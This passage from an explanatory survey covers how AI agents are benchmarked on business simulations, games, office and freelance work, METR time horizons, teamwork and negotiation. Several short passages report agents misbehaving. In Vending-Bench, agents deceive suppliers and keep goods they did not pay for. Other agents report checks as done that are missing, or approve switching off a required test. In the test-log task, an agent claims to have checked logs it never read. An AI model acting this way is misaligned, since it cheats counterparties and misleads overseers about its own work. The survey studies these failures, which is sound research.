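- In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

The score does not penalize any of this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model engaged in less misconduct than earlier Claude models and also earned less. One model is not enough to establish that honesty reduced earnings, but a buyer who looked only at the balance would have preferred the less honest agents.

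### Finishing Pokémon: the model or the harness?

In early 2025 an Anthropic employee, David Hershey, began livestreaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red. Claude failed repeatedly. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the similar Pokémon Blue, but with a harness that gave it a map and separate agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red a year later.

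*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an essay by followers of the project, describes in detail what changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had been stuck for months on puzzles that involve pushing boulders onto floor switches. The essay attributes this to the model's poor vision, while one commenter says it could see the switches but treated them as decoration. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and let the model press more buttons per turn. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, so the zoom tool was probably not decisive. But nobody ran the older models with the new harness, so the effects of the model and the harness can't be separated.

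Gemini's record is more informative because, after the criticism of its first win, later Gemini models finished the game with progressively weaker harnesses, eventually one comparable to Claude's. The first win, in 2025, depended on the special harness, but later models were good enough to finish without most of it.

Memorized walkthroughs also help models play. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze repeated Claude Fable 5's screenshot-only run and read the model's reasoning. The model had written down where to go and what to collect 141 turns before the game revealed it.

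Scoring agents only on whether they reach a goal also hides large differences in efficiency. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts frames of play up to the first major victory in Pokémon Blue. The human record is about 40,000 frames, or 11 minutes. Claude Opus 5 took 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,000 and Grok 4.6 took 477,000.

### Does skill at games carry over?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the skills in their games apply directly to financial strategy and disaster response, but don't test this. The most favorable measurement is in *PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' success in Pokémon battles correlated strongly with their ratings on LLM Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The battles were in text, so the two tests are more alike than they sound.

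Skill at one game doesn't reliably carry over to another. Among the ten models that played both chess and poker in Game Arena, the rank correlation between the two games is about 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Models can also rank differently on business and coding tasks. Grok 4.7 earned more than Claude Opus 5.5 on Vending-Bench but did much worse on FrontierCode 2.0.

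Even a strong correlation could mean either that game skill transfers or that newer models are better overall. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks rise together over time. To show transfer, researchers would have to improve a model's play and then find that it also did better at something else. The early ARC-AGI-3 harnesses failed an easier version of this test, since a harness that nearly solved one game was useless in the next.

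## How are whole jobs and long tasks tested?

Testers can give agents the work itself, which avoids the question of whether a skill shown on a test carries over to the job. Some benchmarks use office tasks or freelance projects and compare the agent's finished product with a professional's. Another approach uses tasks of very different lengths to find the longest ones an agent can usually complete.

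### Office work

TheAgentCompany, which Xu and colleagues released in 2024, simulates a small software firm. The agent works through a browser and a command line, and language models play its colleagues on the firm's chat system. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance, human resources and administration. In one task, the agent must move unfinished work into the next phase of a project, notify the people responsible, run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and revise a report after the project manager comments on it.

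Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent that passes only some of them gets half credit for those. For example, an agent that earns three out of four points scores 37.5%. The best agent at launch, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 30% in 2025. Agents did better at programming than at finance and administration tasks that most people would find easier. In one run, an agent couldn't find the right colleague on the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The benchmark has no human baseline, and these scores are too old to show what current agents can do.

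OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, grades only the finished product and doesn't simulate a firm. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces a document such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the agent's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Ties count in the agent's favor, so an agent whose work was exactly as good as the experts' would score above 50%.

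AA-Briefcase, unlike GDPval, compares agents only with each other. Its 91 tasks belong to office projects that last weeks.

### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects come from 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Scale AI, which helped develop it, says that the median project takes about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

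In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut. In another, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement that matches a recorded voiceover. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit for nearly finished projects.

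At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the rise to 15.8%, because the testers also improved the harness. They let agents operate graphical programs and gave them up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticizes each draft as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, not much less than the median project's value of $200.

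The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an LLM judge. It adjusted the judge until the pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of about 3%. For two newer models, the judge passed far too much work.

| Model | Automation rate according to people | According to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

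The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so it could help track relative progress. Judging this kind of work properly is hard because it takes many of the same skills as doing it. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a realistic picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that can't reliably open and inspect the 3D file won't detect these flaws.

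In fall 2025, the best agents matched professionals in almost half of GDPval's comparisons but in only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of this gap. GDPval tasks often end in documents, which language models are good at producing, while many freelance projects need 3D models, video or audio. Any single estimate of how much professional work agents can do therefore depends heavily on which jobs the testers included.

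Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but even very high scores wouldn't show that an agent could take over a whole profession. A freelance illustrator, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want.

### How to calculate a time horizon

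GDPval scores can't be compared with scores on a coding test, and most benchmarks soon saturate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon, which could cover models from 2019 as well as current ones. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time.

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues at METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and paid bonuses for success and speed. The 170 tasks ranged from picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which takes seconds, to software projects that take many hours. They included the seven research tasks of RE-Bench. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three engineers succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes,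 the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes.

The second step is to run the agent several times on every task. The third is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and b describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The following example uses an invented agent that attempts five tasks ten times each.

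| Human time | Successful runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 10 | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 10 | 19% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and b = 0.73, so the 50% horizon is one hour. Each doubling of the task's length roughly halves the odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which requires a task just over a quarter as long as one with even odds, so the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had nearly the same horizons, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

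An agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, because the horizon doesn't measure the agent's own working time. It is also likely to pass some one-hour tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curves would have predicted about 60% if the runs had been independent.

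### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported faster progress, using new and harder tasks whose answers a program can check. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and put the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

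Models do worse where the work requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a program can check them. Models are improving on these tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a 27-hour task where the hard part is deciding what counts as a good result.

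### Objections to time horizons

To locate the 50% point, testers need tasks that the agent fails about as often as it passes, and METR had few that were long enough for the best models of early 2026. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR had measured the human time for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the new 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The horizon's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

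Kwa and colleagues reply that such errors mostly affect all models alike, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, supports them. It accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the trend itself. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

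The horizon also depends on which people are timed doing the tasks. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An agent with a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times might have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes based on maintainers' times. This difference matters to a company deciding whether to give a task to an agent or to an employee who already knows the project.

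Nearly all the tasks involve software, and the method doesn't work for every kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, so a time horizon can't be estimated from the results. The Center for AI Safety points out that agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. The claim that AI can do "27-hour tasks" should therefore be limited to software.

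Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. In METR's data, however, success rose about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, so models seemed to be behind on messy tasks but not falling further behind. Those data end in early 2025 and include no task as messy as writing a research paper.

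*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. Naam converts models' scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style 80% horizons, which come out 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on the conversion, and some of the tasks that researchers give to agents may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could not score above 80% at any length. But the gap is also large at 50%. OpenAI's agents reached only 46% on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's 50% horizon is 27 hours. Messier tasks are probably a large part of the reason, so a company shouldn't expect METR's figure to apply to its own work.

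### A second look at the statistics

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and allowed the increase in difficulty per doubling to vary.

The relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curves also predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data better than METR's method did.

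The correction mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But they warn that beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data, the relationship could become flat again, or much steeper. If it is flat, models might need only a small improvement to go from a horizon of 30 hours to one of 300.

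### Why long tests are expensive

Checking this would require longer tasks and people to attempt them. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, while the more than 800 human attempts in METR's 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. At $300 an hour for specialists, the new attempts would cost almost a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Even that many attempts might not be enough, because only about half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks succeeded, and failed attempts don't count toward a task's length.

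The Remote Labor Index avoids part of this expense because its freelancers recorded their hours on jobs that clients were already paying for. But people still have to grade every deliverable, so testing each new model adds to the cost.

Long tests also take time to prepare. If the best agents' horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and a new set of tasks takes a year to build, the horizon will grow tenfold before the test is ready.

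## How are collaborative planning and teamwork tested?

Developers sometimes split a long job among several agents. Unlike negotiators, the agents in a teamwork benchmark share a goal, but each has different information, tools or subtasks.

A team of agents can score well without working together. If both agents in a simulated kitchen can reach every ingredient and stove, one can cook the whole meal while the other does nothing, and the team still passes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collab-Overcooked* that many tasks in an earlier cooking benchmark allow this. A benchmark can prevent it by giving each agent something the other needs. Gaia2 does something similar by making an agent work through other agents that control the apps.

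### MultiAgentBench: who reached which milestone

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) has six scenarios. In four, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building something in the video game Minecraft, finding the cause of a database fault, or writing software. In the other two, Werewolf and bargaining, agents compete against each other.

The benchmark also varies which agents communicate with each other. In a star, one planner assigns all the tasks and collects the results. A tree adds layers of planners between the top planner and the other agents. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next, and in a graph the agents talk to each other directly. On the research tasks, the graph and the star had similar scores, while the tree scored worst and used many tokens (the units of text that models process).

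A language model tracks which milestones the team reaches and which agents contributed. An agent's score is the share of all milestones it contributed to, and the team's milestone score is the average over its agents. The example below applies this scoring to an invented team of four agents with four milestones.

| How the team works | Milestones per agent | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 25% |
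| Each agent reaches one milestone | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |
| All agents contribute to everything | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100% |

The team score is the same whether the agents divide the work perfectly or one agent does all of it, although the individual scores differ. The team score also tends to fall as a team grows, even if the work is just as good. The way it is calculated may therefore explain some of the drop that Zhu and colleagues found when they went from one agent to seven.

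An LLM judge separately rates how well the agents communicate and plan. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 out of 100 for coordination but only 0.2 for the task itself, while GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 and 33.6. Agents can evidently seem well coordinated in conversation yet achieve almost nothing. A single coordination score may also combine unrelated skills. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by embodied agents such as robots, scores four coordination abilities separately, and these scores were almost uncorrelated in runs by GPT-5.6 Sol.

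### Collab-Overcooked: a meal that takes two

In Collab-Overcooked, two agents named Bob and Alice prepare one order. Bob has the recipe, an oven, a pot and the place to deliver the food, while Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Neither can finish an order alone, and they can exchange items only by putting them on a shared counter. To make baked pumpkin soup, for example, they have to cooperate twice.

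| Bob's request | Alice's response | What Bob does next |
|---|---|---|
| Slice a pumpkin and put the slices on the counter | Picks up a pumpkin, puts it on the board, cuts it, picks up the slices and puts them on the counter | Bakes the slices, then cooks them in the pot |
| Put a dish on the counter | Picks up a dish and puts it on the counter | Fills the dish with soup and delivers it |

Bob's request has to list every action. In one run, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but left out putting it on the board, and Alice added the missing action. In another, Bob made the same mistake with an eggplant, but Alice copied the request and the step failed.

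The benchmark's process measures show which agent was at fault by comparing each agent's actions with a reference solution. If an agent completes the first d of m reference actions in order, and takes n actions altogether, its efficiency is about 2d / (m + n). Alice's part of the soup has seven reference actions, so if Alice completes the first six but takes nine actions altogether, the efficiency is 12/16, or 75%. A request counts as correct if carrying it out would raise the responding agent's efficiency, and a response counts as correct if it does raise that efficiency.

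GPT-4o, the best model overall, completed 94% of orders at the easiest of six levels, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the hardest. An order counts only if the agents finish it within 1.5 times the shortest possible time. Five pairs of people were nearly perfect at every level.

Most models were better at responding to requests than at making them. They usually got the first request right, but later repeated requests or made them too early. When Sun and colleagues moved a later step to the start of the recipe, the models handled it much better, so the main problem seems to have been keeping track of the recipe. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The method requires a list of every good solution, which is feasible for a recipe but not for most real work.

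### CooperBench: two programmers, one project

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests teamwork in software development. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source project. Each agent sees only its own instructions and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. The grader then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions edit the code in conflicting ways, so the agents have to coordinate.

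Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both features. Across the five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average.

In the version of the paper presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. This makes it less likely that the loss occurs simply because the work is hard to split. It is also less likely that the loss occurs simply because one of the agents couldn't build its feature, since pairs based on the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

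Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't measurably raise the success rate. In one run, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner's code won't exist |
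| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines, reports it as done, and the merged code doesn't contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

Early planning seemed to help. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs ended in conflicting edits, compared with 52% otherwise.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline would be inevitable if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, the rates for three and four agents would be about 57% and 47%, so coordination probably got worse too.

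### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best evidence comes from *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, on 47 of the tasks. One agent working alone solved 26, and a pair in the benchmark's official harness solved 13, so this newer model still solved only half as many tasks when it had to cooperate.

A pair of agents in Relic, the researchers' own harness, solved 28, compared with 26 for one agent. That difference is too small to show that the pair was better, but the harness did remove the loss from working as a pair. In Relic, agents propose rules when a problem keeps recurring, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others depend on. Once the team approves a rule, the harness enforces it, even if a new agent takes over the role.

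Relic solved 79% of the full CooperBench benchmark after Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, as broken. If those tasks are impossible, the human pairs who solved nine out of ten tasks must have worked on a sample with a smaller share of them.

### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark: difficult colleagues

A team's score doesn't show which member caused a failure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests one agent at a time. It places the agent in a team of two to five for 240 tasks adapted from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding tests.

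One teammate follows a script and creates a problem. LLM judges label each message from the tested agent, for example as agreeing or objecting, and the label determines the scripted teammate's next line. Any other teammates are live language models. Code checks the outcome.

Each agent first attempts the task alone with all the facts, and the score includes only tasks it solves this way. It then works once with a cooperative teammate and three times with the difficult one. The table shows the share of points that three leading models earned with the difficult teammate.

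| Ability | Problem the agent faces | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies a result | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| Sharing information | A teammate doesn't realize that a fact matters | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Taking over | A weaker model has left behind faulty or dishonest work | 98% | 84% | 64% |
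| Keeping on track | A senior teammate fixates on a minor problem | 67% | 94% | 84% |
| Taking initiative | Nobody is responsible for something the team needs | 73% | 87% | 72% |
| Emotional intelligence | An upset teammate withholds a key fact | 53% | 43% | 56% |
| Handling conflict | A teammate insists on a worse deal | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| Overall | | 76.6% | 76.5% | 71.0% |

All three models score at least 95% with a cooperative teammate. With a difficult one, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 59.9% overall.

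The conflict scores understate how well the agents perform. In one task, two groups divide camping supplies, and the agent's goal is the best combined result. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a split worth the maximum of 39 points but accepted one worth 37 when the teammate threatened to leave. An agent gets no credit for giving in like this, but the leading models' deals under pressure were still worth 95% of the maximum on average.

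Failing to take initiative can cost more. In another task, a supplier announces a 9% price increase while a colleague with a large approved order is on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it in time, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. Across all 19 models, the agent had noticed the need in only 12% of failures on the initiative tasks. These agents mostly need to get better at looking for problems, since they usually act on the ones they find.

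Good behavior with one teammate doesn't guarantee good behavior in a large team. Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when at least four backed the request. In another task, the agent had to check its teammates' test logs, and a forbidden change was hidden in one of them. With 16 teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 read only some of the logs, missed the change and still made a claim about all of them in 74% of runs. GPT-6 Astra always read all 16.

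Wu and colleagues took the eight abilities from research on human teams but report no human scores on these tasks, so it is unclear whether an overall score of 77% is worse than a typical colleague would get. People's only role was to check a sample of 40 of the judges' labels, and they agreed with 33.

### When are several agents better than one?

A team uses more tokens than a single agent, so it may win only because it did more work. A fair comparison would give both the same token budget. Du and colleagues didn't equalize tokens, but they recorded them in 360 runs on ten software projects. The table shows how many groups of related requirements the finished software met in full.

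| Setup | Requirement groups met | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| The same team with a fixed formula for choosing actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same team with Relic's enforced rules as well | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The ordinary team did about twice as well as one agent but used 13 times as many tokens. For the same money, a developer could run the single agent 13 times and keep the best result, if there were a reliable way to identify it. The closest to an equal-budget comparison is between the single agent and the team with the formula, which met 71% more requirement groups with 26% more tokens. This favors teams, but the formula also changed how the agents worked, and the single agent didn't have it. A better harness might have helped the single agent too.

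The formula chooses routine actions without calling a language model. It cut the team's token use by about 90% while results fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary team used most of its tokens to decide what to do next.

Agent teams have drawbacks besides using more tokens. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent teams, warn that one agent's invented fact can spread through a team until nobody can tell where it started. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that teams can hold back their strongest member, and that more capable models gain less from working together.

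Wu and colleagues' tests measure only how much teamwork hurts performance, not how much it helps. On tasks the models could solve alone, working in a cooperative team lowered the leading models' scores by 3 points and open models' scores by 17. The best models of late 2026 therefore seem to lose little by sharing information with helpful partners, though these tasks rarely require two agents to edit the same code at once.

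Teams probably help most when the parts of a job hardly affect each other. On the search test BrowseComp, a team of Claude Mythos 5 agents did better than a single agent, presumably using more tokens. Agents can search different sources without interfering with each other, but two CooperBench agents can each write working code and still end up with a broken program when the grader combines their work.

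## How is negotiation between two agents tested?

The two programming agents in CooperBench share the goal of making the merged code work. Two negotiators also need each other, since neither gains anything without a deal, but any extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. This conflict makes a negotiation hard to grade, because there is no correct price to compare with and an agent's result depends on the other agent.

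### Limits, surplus and the pie

Suppose someone is selling a used bicycle and already has an offer of $100 from a neighbor. That offer is the seller's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what the seller gets if talks with a new buyer fail. The seller's reservation value, the worst terms worth accepting, is therefore $100. The new buyer could get an equally good bicycle from a shop for $140, so the buyer's reservation value is $140. Neither side knows the other's reservation value, but any price between $100 and $140 leaves both better off than walking away. This range is called the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA).

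If they settle on $130, the seller's surplus (the gain over the BATNA) is $30 and the buyer's is $10. The total pie is $40, and the seller has taken 75% of it. Any other price in the zone would divide the same $40 differently. If the shop charged $90, there would be no zone, and a good negotiator would walk away.

When there are several issues, the negotiators can also change the total number of points they earn between them. Say an employer and a job candidate have to agree on a start date and the number of days the candidate works from home. The candidate gets 40 points for working entirely from home and 10 for the latest start date. The employer gets 40 points for the earliest start date and 10 for having the candidate always work in the office. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

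| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Total pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 20 + 5 = 25 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 50 |
| Work from home, start early | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Negotiation researchers call increasing a deal's total value "creating value" and taking a larger share of it "claiming value". Both deals in the table split the total equally, so a score based only on shares would rate them the same. To find the better deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about, and each risks revealing something the other can exploit.

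### NegotiationArena: three games and a show of despair

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia et al., 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, the first widely used platform for bargaining between language models. It has three games.

| Game | Starting position | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exchange | One agent has 25 X and 5 Y, the other 5 X and 25 Y | End up with as many items as possible |
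| Ultimatum | One agent has $100, the other has nothing | Agree on a split, or both get nothing |
| Sale | An object costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer | Get the best price |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played one another 60 times in each order. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying an average of 41, which gave it 95% of the surplus. As sellers, all four models got similar prices.

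The order of play could matter more than the model. In the exchange game between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games when it went second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it went second. Testing only one order would have made whichever model went second look clearly better.

Bianchi and colleagues then had GPT-4 play against itself and gave the second player a persona. Telling it to fake desperation and beg raised its payoff by as much as 20%. Telling it to be cunning and insulting was riskier. In the ultimatum game, the insulting player won 82% of the decisive games, but that rate excludes games where talks collapsed and both sides got nothing. Because some talks collapsed, its average payoff was about $49, the same as without a persona.

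GPT-4 also seemed to default to meeting in the middle. When the object was worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it had cost the seller, the buyer countered the seller's opening price with a higher offer 41% of the time.

Higher opening prices went with higher final prices (a correlation of 0.72), which Bianchi and colleagues interpret as anchoring, the human tendency to rely too much on the first number mentioned. But the seller's cost varied from game to game, and a seller with a higher cost has good reason to both open and settle higher, so the correlation probably overstates the effect. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four leading models, found that people adapted to the situation, while the models took positions at the extremes of the ZOPA regardless of their bargaining strength.

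### The 2025 competition: one model, many prompts

A company that deploys a negotiating agent chooses its instructions as well as its model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) studies the instructions through a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites a later total of 182,812.

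A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Warm agents reached deals more often but earned fewer points per deal. In the negotiations with several issues, the additional deals more than made up for the worse terms. For example, a warm agent that closed 80% of its negotiations at 50 points each would average 40 points per negotiation, while a cold one that closed 60% at 60 points each would average 36.

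Dominant agents earned more points per deal, but at the expense of the total pie. They were not measurably better at reaching deals.

The overall winner's prompt combined both strengths by making the agent prepare before the talks. The agent had to rank its goals, set a walk-away price, and work out what the other side probably wanted. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for how its counterparts felt about the negotiation. The agent that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing their positions, and they rated it among the worst to deal with.

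Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. GPT-4o-mini was small even by 2024 standards, and stronger models may respond less to a friendly tone.

### PieArena: copies, rivals and business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenarios from MBA negotiation courses. Two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a formula converts the final contract into a payoff for each. The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13, partly by checking that a model would walk away when no deal was acceptable to both sides. They used three kinds of pairing.

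| Pairing | Who negotiates | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-play | Two copies of a model, or two students | How much of the possible pie do they create? |
| Cross-play | Two different models | Who takes the larger share? |
| Human play | A student and GPT-5 | How does an agent compare with trained people? |

In mirror-play on a job offer, 23 pairs of students created an average of 87% of the maximum joint value. GPT-5 created 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 created 80%. The researchers built a harness that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. It raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% but GPT-5 only to 97%, so it mainly helped models that had been missing good trades.

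For cross-play, PieArena needs a ranking. The usual Bradley–Terry method, which fits Elo-style ratings to wins and losses, would treat taking 51% of the pie the same as taking 95%. Zhu and colleagues therefore model the share itself. They assume that agent A's share varies from run to run according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with this mean:

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = θ_A − θ_B + γx + φ

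The two θs are the agents' skills. The term γx adjusts for who speaks first, with x equal to +1 if A does and −1 if B does. The last term, φ, is the built-in advantage of A's role in that scenario. A program finds the values that best fit all the runs.

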